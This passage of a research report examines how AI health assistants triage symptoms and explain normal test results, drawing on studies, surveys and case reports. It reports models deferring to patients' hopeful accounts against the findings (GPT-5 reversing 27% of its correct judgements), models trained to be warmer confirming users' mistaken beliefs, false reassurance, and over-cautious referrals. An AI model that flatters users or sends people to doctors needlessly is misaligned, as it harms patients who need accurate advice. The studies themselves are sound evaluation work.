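Most coverage of the study led with the share of emergencies that the system under-triaged, which Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reported as 52%. That is 33 of 64 replies. All 33 came from the ketoacidosis and asthma scenarios, 28 of them from asthma.

After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four more with classic symptoms: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 replies. Adding these replies to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, although that figure too depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. The researchers concluded that the assistant recognises unmistakable emergencies but can miss a patient who is stable now and likely to get worse.

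OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access at the time. The point about follow-up questions has some merit, because the test message told ChatGPT Health to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

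Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the original cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest being GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used both the original message and a version written in a patient's own style. The models answered the patient-style version either freely or with a single letter for the level of urgency. The table shows how often the models sent the four emergency cases to the emergency department.

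| Case | Original message | Patient's style, free answer | Patient's style, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 to 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 12 of 12 | 7 to 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The results are ranges because two AI models graded the free answers and sometimes disagreed. By their grading, under-triage was 17% with the original message, 50% with free answers and 21% with single letters. But every free answer graded as under-triage still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For the ketoacidosis case without findings, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. A physician who reviewed a sample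 of the answers considered this advice safe, and also doubted that the asthma case without findings was a clear emergency.

These six models never missed ketoacidosis when they saw the findings, in any format the researchers used. In free answers they did better with findings than without, whereas ChatGPT Health had done worse. However, this comparison used only one of the 16 variations of each case, and ChatGPT Health had got three of these four right. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran all 16 variations of the ketoacidosis case without findings on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so only nine times. A model that gives the right advice in one version of a case can therefore fail when incidental details change.

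### Google's summaries of liver tests

Google's AI Overviews often answer people who have not entered a result. Someone who searches for the normal range of a liver test gets a general answer and has to compare it with their own report. The Guardian published its investigation of the misleading liver-test ranges in January 2026.

Google then removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests", according to the diabetes charity DRWF. A Google spokesperson declined to comment on individual removals but said the company works on "broad improvements" when summaries miss some context. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the change. She also pointed out that a search for "lft reference range" still produced a summary, Android Authority reports. Many people would type "LFT", short for liver function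 test, because their report uses the abbreviation.

Health organisations had anticipated the problem. The British Liver Trust says that 70 of them contributed to a report on Google's AI results in May 2025, eight months before the Guardian's investigation. In a survey of the Patient Information Forum's members, 49% had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their own subject in AI Overviews. The survey counted organisations that had noticed an error, so it doesn't measure what share of the summaries were wrong.

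The charity's other objection was that people with serious liver disease can have normal results, which Lab Tests Online UK's *Liver Blood Tests* confirms. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) describes how this can happen in advanced cirrhosis, when scar tissue has replaced much of the liver. The few remaining liver cells have little enzyme left to leak into the blood, so the values can fall back into the normal range.

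The charity, now called Liver UK, signed an open letter in November 2026 asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information, Liver UK (2026) reports. The letter also asks for monitoring of how such information affects patient safety.

### The assistant sees only what the user provides

A search summary is an extreme example of a more general limitation, which also affected the 61-year-old man who didn't mention his weight loss.

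Because of this limitation, a chatbot with extensive medical knowledge can still fail to help its user. In the British study by Bean and colleagues, people using chatbots identified the problem only about a third of the time, but the same chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full written scenario. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chatbots often mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but didn't ask for the missing detail or make sure that the user's final decision reflected that condition.

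An assistant can make up for missing information by asking for it, but in late 2024 chatbots often didn't. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* reports that physicians graded 888 replies from four chatbots and found between 21.6% and 43.2% of them problematic, depending on the chatbot. One fault they looked for was failing to take a history. For example, a reply about "period bleeding" might assume the woman was still menstruating, without asking whether she had been through menopause. Bleeding after menopause needs a prompt check for cancer.

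More recent models ask questions more often, but the rate differs between models. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let their six models answer freely, 37% of replies contained at least one direct question to the patient. The share was 52% for Gemini 3 Flash and 17% for Claude Opus 4.6. In 60% of replies, the models made their advice conditional on something they had not been told, which protects even a user who never writes back. For instance, they advised emergency care if a glucose reading was above a certain level.

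All of those messages described a health problem and asked how soon the person should see a doctor. Someone who pastes in a normal blood panel and asks whether anything is wrong gives much less indication that information is missing. Models may therefore respond with questions less often when results are normal.

Having assistants ask more questions isn't a complete solution either. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompting models to gather more history lowered their diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. They contrast it with a randomised study of 13,917 people by Breda and colleagues, in which assistants that interviewed users systematically before suggesting a diagnosis did better than those that let the user lead.

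### Treating missing information as good news

A doctor who doesn't know whether a patient has lost weight still has to allow for the possibility, but an assistant may proceed as if the patient had said no. In the earlier calculation, this means starting from the pre-test probability of a healthy person, so the normal result lowers an estimate of the risk that was already too low.

Sivanathan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A 41-year-old woman tells an assistant that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it was the worst of her life, or that it peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase. These details suggest bleeding around the brain. The assistant doesn't ask about them, calls the headache a tension headache or migraine, and recommends routine follow-up.

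Auger and Scott ran 1,000 simulated headache consultations and varied how much of the history the models received. With a complete history, the models flagged that it was too early to decide in 5.2% of cases. With only 20% of the information, this rose to only 13.8%. The models also didn't widen the range of diagnoses, although a doctor with so little information should.

Users can't rely on an assistant's stated confidence to tell them when its advice is wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues had ChatGPT Health rate its confidence in each answer. Its ratings averaged 79% for correct advice and 76% for wrong advice, and the gap disappeared when they compared answers to the same case.

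The resulting errors are mostly things the model leaves out. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a benchmark of 4,249 decisions about patients' care in which 76.6% of the models' errors were omissions, such as not recommending a test that the patient needed. Telling the man with the weight loss only that "all of your results are normal" would be an error of this kind.

It is less certain why models do this. Sivanathan and colleagues attribute it to training. A language model first learns to predict the most probable continuation of a text, and later to give answers that people like. Neither teaches it that missing a rare, deadly disease is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than experiment. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found conditional advice in 60% of replies, which suggests that models with the same basic training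 can learn to allow for what they don't know.

### Following the user's hopes

People often tell an assistant what they hope to hear, such as "my bloods are normal, so it's probably just stress". In Ramaswamy's study, half of the messages said that friends or family had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health departed from its baseline advice in 13.3% of replies to these messages and 3.3% of replies to the others.

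Of the 40 changes in advice, 21 were towards less urgent care, which is close to an even split, although the published summary of this result emphasises that most changes went in that direction. In borderline cases, only three of 480 replies fell below the lowest level of care the physicians considered safe. In the cases with one right answer, playing the symptoms down made no clear difference to under-triage. The experiment shows that a comment from a relative can make the advice less stable, but gives only weak evidence that it makes the advice too reassuring.

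A test by Shen and colleagues gives stronger evidence, at least for one model. They gave several models two versions of 40 cases, one plain and one in which the patient's account contradicted the medical findings. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking. GPT-5 reached the right conclusion from the plain version but dropped it when it read the denial. It reversed nine of its correct judgements (27%) in this way, compared with 15% for Qwen3-Max, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for DeepSeek.

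Shen and colleagues suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to patients, but they didn't test this directly. Extra training on medical texts didn't stop a small Qwen model from deferring. It reversed 27% of its correct judgements without that training and half of them with it.

Some experimental evidence supports the link with agreeableness. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study in Nature by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more likely to confirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user is upset, as people waiting for test results often are.

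The findings in Shen's cases were abnormal, so a careful model could use them to question the patient's account. When every value is in range, the report seems to support the hopeful interpretation, and a model could question it only by knowing what the tests can miss. Models might accept the patient's account more easily when results are normal, but these experiments did not include such cases.

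### Estimating the risk after a negative test

An assistant that has been given the symptoms and doesn't simply tell the user what they hope to hear must still estimate how much a negative test lowers the risk. For *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4 the five cases that Morgan and colleagues had given to clinicians, running each case 100 times. The table shows GPT-4's median estimates for the four realistic cases.

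| Disease and test | GPT-4 before the test | GPT-4 after a negative result | Evidence after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 72% | 25% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 1% | 0.2% | below 0.05% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 3% | 5% | 0.4–3% |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 26% | 5% | 0–0.1% |

In 2023, GPT-4, then the leading model, estimated the risk of disease after a negative result in five cases. Its estimates were on average closer to the evidence than the clinicians' in all five. In the four realistic cases, its typical estimate was still too high, but clinicians overestimated the risk by more. The fifth case was a textbook question about a test that never misses the disease, and GPT-4 correctly put the remaining risk at zero every time.

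The pneumonia figures contain a warning, though. Going from 72% to 25% means multiplying the odds by about 0.13. The evidence supports a factor of about 0.33, so GPT-4 treated a clear X-ray as much stronger evidence than it is. Its final estimate was still too high only because its starting estimate was far too high. If it had started from the correct 25% to 42% and applied the same factor, it would have put the remaining risk at 4% to 9%, about half the true figure. (This calculation uses medians over many runs, so it is only approximate.)

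In the heart case, GPT-4's median estimate of risk rose after a normal exercise test, when it should have fallen. Its estimates were often in a reasonable range, but it did not reliably reach them by updating a starting risk.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) later tested how leading models revised their judgements as new information arrived. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models did worse than senior doctors, were overconfident, and rarely chose the answer that the new information made no difference. For someone worried about cancer, most of the normal values on a routine blood panel make no difference to how likely cancer is. A model that draws some conclusion from each of 30 normal values could therefore give far more reassurance than they justify.

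*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) reports the opposite of over-reassurance in an intensive care task. Its main model, Qwen3-8B, responded too little to good news compared with bad. Zeng and Zhang had models estimate the chance that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, then changed the patient's breathing measurements for the worse or the better. A strong change for the worse raised Qwen3-8B's estimate by 45 percentage points on average, while an equally strong improvement lowered it by only 26. Changing irrelevant measurements did not affect the estimate.

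But its estimate also depended on the previous risk estimate it was given. When Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current measurements the same and raised only the previous estimate in the message from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 points. If other assistants behave the same way, one that begins a conversation by calling the risk low may keep its later estimates too low.

This study is weak evidence of how well the leading assistants would estimate someone's risk of bowel cancer after a normal FIT. Its models were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and one of them, Qwen3-8B, was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator. The breathing measurement in the study also improved over some hours, which is different from a single negative test.

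### Sending too many people to a doctor

Several of these results suggest too much caution, which was also the most common error in Ramaswamy's study. Among patients who could safely have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health told 65% to see a doctor. Healthcare Brew reports that the tool sent none of them to the emergency department, so the usual result would have been an unnecessary appointment.

Some of these errors are debatable. One patient was a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and the physicians had decided that monitoring at home was enough. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 replies. Many people would prefer an assistant that erred toward caution, especially since bowel cancer patients sometimes mistake their bleeding for piles.

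Findings also shifted newer models' errors towards caution. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had their six models answer freely, the two AI graders judged the answers too urgent 76 times and not urgent enough 34 times for cases with findings. For cases with symptoms only, the numbers were 94 and 103. Many of the findings were abnormal, so these results don't show how the models would respond to a completely normal report. But they are evidence against the idea that laboratory values always make models underestimate urgency.

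Over-caution with some patients doesn't make up for false reassurance with others, such as a woman told that her normal CA125 rules out ovarian cancer. The two errors are also hard to reduce together. ChatGPT Health sent far fewer mild cases to a doctor when it was given findings, but the same tendency to treat findings as reassuring may have led it to underestimate ketoacidosis. A company that trains its assistant to recommend fewer unnecessary appointments could make it more falsely reassuring without noticing.

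### Which findings may no longer hold

Companies update their assistants so often that any of these results may be out of date. OpenAI told Pulse that it continuously updates the model behind ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their extra emergency cases less than three weeks after the main test, but could not be sure they were testing the same version.

The missed cases of ketoacidosis are among the findings least likely to still hold. According to the researchers' log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-5, and the six models in the later comparison never missed ketoacidosis when given the findings. The suicide-help banner is a separate feature that OpenAI could have changed at any time since January. GPT-4's estimates from 2023 and the chatbot replies from late 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-5's tendency to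 side with the patient may not have carried over to its successors, since other models of the same period showed much less of it.

Low urgency ratings have been more persistent for the asthma case without findings. All six later models usually rated it below an emergency in every format, although the reviewing physician's doubts make it unclear whether this is an error.

Missing information is likely to outlast all of these. A better model may be more likely to ask the man with the normal blood panel whether he has lost weight, but it can't infer the answer from his blood results. If he has connected his medical records and they include an earlier weight, the model could compare it with a recent one.

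## Do people skip follow-up after an AI has explained their results?

Surveys give a rough estimate of how many people miss medical appointments after consulting AI. But nobody has measured how often an explanation of a normal result is the cause, or how many of those people needed the appointment.

### What the surveys asked

Two American surveys come closest to answering this question. One is KFF's poll from early 2026. The polling company Gallup carried out the other with West Health, a group of non-profit organisations. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* describes the Gallup survey's results. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the exact question, which asked whether there had been a time when people "did not go see a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen"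 because of information or advice from AI.

| | KFF | West Health-Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 24 February to 2 March 2026 | 27 October to 22 December 2025 |
| Full sample | 1,343 US adults | 5,660 US adults |
| Who answered | 407 who had used AI for physical health in the past year | 2,407 who had used AI for health in the past 30 days |
| Question | Did they later follow up with a doctor or other provider? | Did information or advice from AI lead them to miss a visit? |
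| Result | 58% did and 42% did not | 14% said yes |

KFF's finding comes from a single poll, which can't show the "startling new trend" that TechTarget's *42% of patients using AI for health don't follow up* described. The 42% is not a count of skipped visits, because it would include anyone whose rash cleared up by itself. It may also include people who saw a doctor first, used AI to understand what they had heard, and had no reason to go back. The margin of error is six percentage points either way.

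Gallup's question is more useful because it covers visits people would otherwise have made. But respondents had to guess what they would have done without AI, and Gallup didn't check their answers against medical records.

Raynes and Maese estimate that the 14% represents about 14 million US adults. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) says that about 66 million adults have used AI for health. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million. The estimate seems to rest on a larger group of users. The 2,407 people who answered the question made up 43% of the sample before weighting, but only 25% of adults said they had used AI for health information or advice. The percentage is therefore safer to use than the 14 million estimate.

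West Health also says that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". That figure and the 14% who missed a visit add up to 98%, so the 84% are probably the people who answered "no" to Gallup's question. Someone who had no reason to see a doctor that month would also have answered "no".

In Gallup's survey, 46% of users said AI had made them more confident about talking to a provider or asking questions, and 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier. Nineteen percent also said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, but this figure is harder to interpret because someone who wrongly skipped a test might also call it unnecessary until they learned they had the disease.

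Later surveys have not settled whether people skip follow-up. In May 2026, KFF surveyed 2,480 adults about health information again, but it reported how often people checked with a doctor only for information from social media. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June. Among those who used chatbots, 39% did so to understand lab results and 29% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The questions Pew has published don't cover what they decided.

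### Why a missed visit may not be false reassurance

Gallup's question does not separate people who were falsely reassured from people who skipped a visit they didn't need. The 61-year-old man who cancelled his appointment after his normal blood panel was falsely reassured, and he would answer "yes". So would a woman who cancelled an unnecessary visit after a chatbot told her that her cold would clear up without treatment.

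Neither survey asked whether the missed visit followed a test result, let alone a normal one. In Gallup's survey, 44% of recent users had asked AI to interpret medical information, but the published results don't show how many of them missed a visit. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026) describes a 42-year-old woman in Texas who asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections instead of calling her doctor. She may be missing care she needs, but her case doesn't involve a test result.

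Cost and poor access to care make the figures even harder to interpret, because they can lead people both to use AI and to miss care. Among the recent users Gallup surveyed, 27% said they used AI because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, 14% because they couldn't pay, and 16% because they couldn't reach a provider. The share who used AI because they couldn't pay was 32% among users with household incomes below $24,000 a year and 2% among those with incomes of at least $180,000.

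KFF's figures for young adults show the same difficulty. Of all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had used it without following up, so nearly six in ten young users did not follow up. But young users also had more trouble getting care. Of the under-30s who had used AI for health, 38% said a major reason for using it was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. Young adults are also healthier on average, so fewer of them would have needed to see a doctor.

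Gallup partly avoids this problem by asking about visits missed because of AI. But a person can have several reasons for missing a visit. If a chatbot says a symptom is probably harmless and the person also can't afford a visit, either reason might have been enough on its own.

People may also skip a visit without being fully convinced by the AI. Of the recent users Gallup surveyed, only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, but 14% had missed a visit because of that information. Even if everyone with strong trust had missed a visit, about 70% of those who missed one did not have strong trust. Some of them may have known that a risk remained and decided to accept it. That can still harm them, but a clearer explanation of the risk would not necessarily change their decision.

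The surveys could also miss people who have been falsely reassured. Someone with no plans to see a doctor might read that their results were normal and then ignore a new symptom. They might not think of themselves as having skipped a visit. If they had read the explanation six months earlier, they might not connect it with their decision to ignore the symptom.

### From the chatbot's knowledge to the user's decision

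In their British study, Bean and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ changed people's decisions by comparing chatbot users with similar people who didn't use one. Participants listed the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms and chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

The chatbots knew much more than their users learned from them:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
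|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, with the full scenario | 91–99% |
| Chatbot in conversation with a user | 66–73% |
| User's final answer | Below 35% |

Some of the loss happened because users didn't tell the chatbot what they knew. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could tell them.

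More of the loss came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that users then put in their answers, 39% were relevant, so users were little better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The control group did better, with more than 40% naming a relevant condition, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

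Small differences in wording could change the advice. Science News describes two participants who were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

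The chatbots were less accurate at deciding what to do, choosing the right action in only 56% of cases even when given the full scenario. People using them chose the right action no more often than the control group, and participants in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended. The study therefore gives no evidence that chatbots made people put off care more than their usual sources would have.

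The study shows that a correct warning may have no effect on the user. An assistant could tell the man with the blood panel to keep his appointment, and he might still remember only that his results were normal. However, the study used models from 2024, and its participants were imagining someone else's symptoms. Patients who are frightened or in pain may act differently.

In a German trial, ChatGPT moved more people towards seeking care than away from it. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people how urgently they would seek care for symptoms that real patients had described. They then showed each person a recommendation from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and asked again.

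| After seeing the recommendation from | Chose more urgent care | Chose less urgent care | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13% | 4% | 55% | 54% |
| Ada | 11% | 16% | 53% | 65% |

People who saw Ada's advice were more likely to choose less urgent care, and their decisions became more accurate, mainly because more of them recognised cases they could treat at home. People who saw ChatGPT's advice became worse at recognising those cases, and the share they identified correctly fell from 16% to 8%. Knowing whether a tool reduces or increases doctor visits is therefore not enough to tell whether it causes or prevents harm.

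Wrong advice from ChatGPT persuaded some participants to abandon the right choice. This happened in 14 of the 36 cases where a participant had chosen correctly before seeing an incorrect recommendation. The trial used symptoms without test results, and participants saw a finished reply instead of having a conversation with ChatGPT.

Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people while they used the tools. Participants readily accepted advice that fitted their own experience, but when it contradicted what they believed, some became confused and decided to see a doctor quickly. Someone who already thinks their tiredness comes from stress might accept "your results are normal" without much thought, although the interviews didn't test this.

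### Trust in inaccurate answers

People also have trouble telling when a medical answer is poor. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on a website. Four doctors rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In one of three experiments, 96 members of the public rated a selection of answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

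| Average rating | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| I would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| I would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

In one experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right only about half the time. In another, participants trusted the AI's less accurate answers about as much as the doctors' answers, but those answers did not make them less willing to seek medical attention. The small differences in the last row could be due to chance, and Shekar and colleagues were more concerned that poor answers would send people to a doctor unnecessarily.

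Some answers labelled "low accuracy" were not necessarily wrong, because most of the reviewing doctors had marked them "maybe". The doctors' own answers were short notes on a website, and some were hard to follow. Participants might have trusted their own doctor more. GPT-3 is now far behind the leading models, so its error rate has little bearing on today's assistants. But people could still find it hard to spot a poor answer, especially when every sentence in it is true.

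*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) distinguishes trust, a broad impression of a system, from reliance, a judgement about each case. It cites research in which explanations made people rely more on AI without helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, while information about uncertainty reduced over-reliance. If this applies to test results, a clear account of what 30 blood values measure could make a user more willing to rely on the answer without helping them notice that it leaves out their weight loss.

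### Individual cases

The closest case to false reassurance from an AI's explanation of test results is a doctor's account of a delayed lupus diagnosis. Zaid Fadul, who runs a private practice, told Medscape Medical News about a patient who had asked AI to interpret her private laboratory results. The feedback was vague, and she put off seeing a doctor. Fadul later diagnosed lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, and said the episode had delayed the diagnosis by six months. Awesome Capital's *Beyond the Bots* (2026) reproduces the Medscape article.

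Fadul blamed the AI for considering only the laboratory data and not her symptoms. But he also said it had "likely included lupus on a broad list of possibilities", which suggests he was partly guessing what it had told her. If lupus was on the list, some of her results may have been abnormal, and the case could be an example of a warning that wasn't urgent enough rather than false reassurance about normal results.

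The two published cases described earlier, of the man whom ChatGPT reassured during a transient ischaemic attack and the Irishman with oesophageal cancer, did not involve test results. They show that people can put off care after a chatbot reassures them, but not how often this happens. Someone who correctly stayed at home after consulting a chatbot is unlikely to be the subject of a case report.

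A calming explanation does not always end follow-up, as the case of Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee, shows. According to KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You*, her doctor told her that her blood tests were fine overall. But she noticed a raised carbon dioxide level and a low anion gap, a measure of the balance of salts in the blood. She wrote back to ask about them and consulted Claude while she waited. Claude reported nothing alarming, and she said she wasn't anxious.

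Miller still sent her doctor a couple of follow-up messages. After four weeks, the doctor ordered repeat blood work and an extra test Miller had suggested, and the results were normal. Miller said using AI had left her better informed. Her story doesn't show whether the extra tests were necessary, or whether she would have been just as persistent without Claude.

### No trial of AI explanations of normal results

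As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to receive an AI's explanation of their own normal results and then recorded whether they sought care. Without such a trial, researchers can't say whether these explanations make people more or less likely to get the follow-up they need.

Most of the closest studies didn't measure whether people skip follow-up. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (2026), Alarifi, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned 803 people online to read either a brain scan report or ChatGPT's simplified version. Average comprehension was slightly higher with the simplified version (5.78 versus 5.61 out of 7), and anxiety was almost identical in the two groups. The participants weren't reading about their own brains, and the researchers didn't ask them whether they would see a doctor.

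People who understood the report better tended to be slightly more anxious, which Alarifi and colleagues call a "paradox of clarity". But this was only a correlation, and the simplified report improved understanding without raising anxiety. Participants in the larger radiology study described earlier were asked about follow-up, but they were also imagining that the reports were theirs.

Xanthos (2026) argues in *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* that understanding, reassurance and later care need to be measured separately. A patient may fully understand a result and still miss an appointment, or may remain worried and go. Xanthos cites a review of 46 trials, only one of which included a direct question to patients about how reassured they felt. Reassurance was therefore hard to study even before AI was involved.

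*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment with real patients at a large hospital in Sichuan, China, that randomly gave some of them access to a medical chatbot when they booked an appointment online. These patients had already decided to see a doctor, so the experiment could not detect people who stayed away because a chatbot had reassured them.

In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, 131 adults used an AI assistant on a test version of a portal to understand their laboratory results. About 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again, but the study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether participants sought care. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two randomised trials testing whether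 plain-language versions of medical documents improve neurosurgery patients' conversations with doctors in Germany. These trials, too, start with people already receiving care.

AI can also encourage people to seek tests. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a randomised trial, a chatbot and a single AI-written message each increased people's intention to take a stool test for bowel cancer more than expert-written material did. The AI had no clear advantage for colonoscopy. The trial didn't measure how many people went on to take either test. The messages were also meant to promote screening, whereas someone who asks about a normal result may be looking for a reason not to have another test.

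## How should an assistant explain a normal result?

An assistant that explains a normal result has to tell the person what the test found, what it could have missed and what to do next. There are no trials of AI explanations to draw on, so the five steps in the table are based on experiments with written results, research on how GPs talk to patients, and guidance for doctors who suspect cancer.

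| Step | What the assistant does | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks why the person had the test and whether any symptoms continue | Extrapolated from the arithmetic of residual risk and from advice to GPs |
| 2 | Says what the test looked for and what it cannot detect | Extrapolated from trials that measured how reassured people felt, not whether they were right |
| 3 | States the residual risk in words, and adds a count of people only where sound figures exist | Direct for the words, from experiments with smear and Covid results; extrapolated for the count |
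| 4 | Says whether the person still needs follow-up | Extrapolated from guidelines for doctors |
| 5 | Names the changes that should bring the person back, and by when | Extrapolated from interviews with patients and expert opinion |

NHS Test and Trace, England's testing service, has already put the third step into practice. HPRU BSE's *Exploring the impact of COVID-19 testing messages on residual risk* (2023), a summary from a British research unit on health behaviour, reports that after the experiment with lateral flow tests, the service changed the message it sent to everyone who received a negative result. The unit thinks this probably improved people's understanding, but does not report measuring this.

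### Asking before answering

Bradley and colleagues advise that a GP who follows up a colleague's test should find out why the colleague ordered it. An assistant is in much the same position, because it did not order the test and has often seen only the report.

The reason a patient was tested is evidence about their risk. Watson, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, studied British patients whose GPs had checked their blood for inflammation. Of those with normal results, 1.28% were diagnosed with cancer within a year, a higher rate than among patients who had no such test. This is probably because GPs test the people they are worried about.

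An assistant can learn much of what it needs by asking "Did you have this test because of a symptom, and do you still have it?" and "Have you lost weight without trying, or had any bleeding you can't explain?" Naming specific symptoms helps because, as the American Academy of Family Physicians points out, patients may not know which information is relevant. If the person doesn't answer, the assistant can still give conditional advice, such as that they don't need follow-up if they feel well but should make an appointment if the symptom continues.

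Earlier results are also worth asking for. In *Blood test trend versus single threshold abnormality to discriminate cancer from non-cancer*, Nicholson, Bankhead and colleagues (2026) studied 275,205 English patients with unexpected weight loss. Average blood values in those who turned out to have cancer began to diverge from the other patients' three to five years before the weight loss, but for most tests the averages stayed inside the reference interval throughout. An assistant that can see several years of results could notice such a change even when each result is normal. But these are averages over large groups, and one person's values also vary for harmless reasons, so a drift is only a reason to ask the doctor about it.

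### Describing the test and the risk

One or two sentences about the test are usually enough to explain a normal result. A smear test, for example, looks for changes in the cells of the cervix and cannot find ovarian cancer. In *Improving the quality of the written information sent to women about cervical screening*, Goldsmith, Bankhead and Austoker (2006) reviewed 32 papers and recommended simple statements of the result over complicated descriptions. They also wanted the invitation leaflet to explain false negatives, so that women would know about them before the test. The evidence was mostly of low quality.

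The assistant can then state the remaining risk in one more sentence, such as "This makes bowel cancer very unlikely, but there is still a small chance". A count of people is only worth adding if it comes from people of a similar age, with similar symptoms, who had the same test.

### Safety-netting after a normal test

The last two steps in the table are part of what doctors call safety-netting, which means telling a patient what remains uncertain, which changes they should come back for, and by when. Roger Neighbour, a British GP, introduced the term in 1987. *The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)* lists the three questions he wanted doctors to ask themselves: what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. For a patient with a cough and a clear X-ray, a doctor might expect the cough to go within three weeks, take a longer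 cough as a sign that they were wrong, and see the patient again if that happened.

In Britain, NICE's *Recommendations on patient support, safety netting and the diagnostic process* warns doctors that a normal chest X-ray or stool test for hidden blood can be a false negative in someone who might have cancer. It asks them to explain which symptoms to watch for and when to return. The doctor can agree a date for a review with the patient, or leave it to the patient to come back if symptoms persist, worsen or recur, or if the patient is still concerned.

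Macmillan Cancer Support's *Patient support, safety netting and diagnostic access guidance* calls the normal result a pitfall. It advises doctors to give specific time frames and to tell patients that persistent symptoms need further action even after a normal test. Cancer Research UK's *Managing non-specific symptoms of cancer and safety netting* (2022) tells GPs not to let a negative result reassure them if they still have concerns, and to keep monitoring patients until their symptoms are explained, resolve or lead to a referral.

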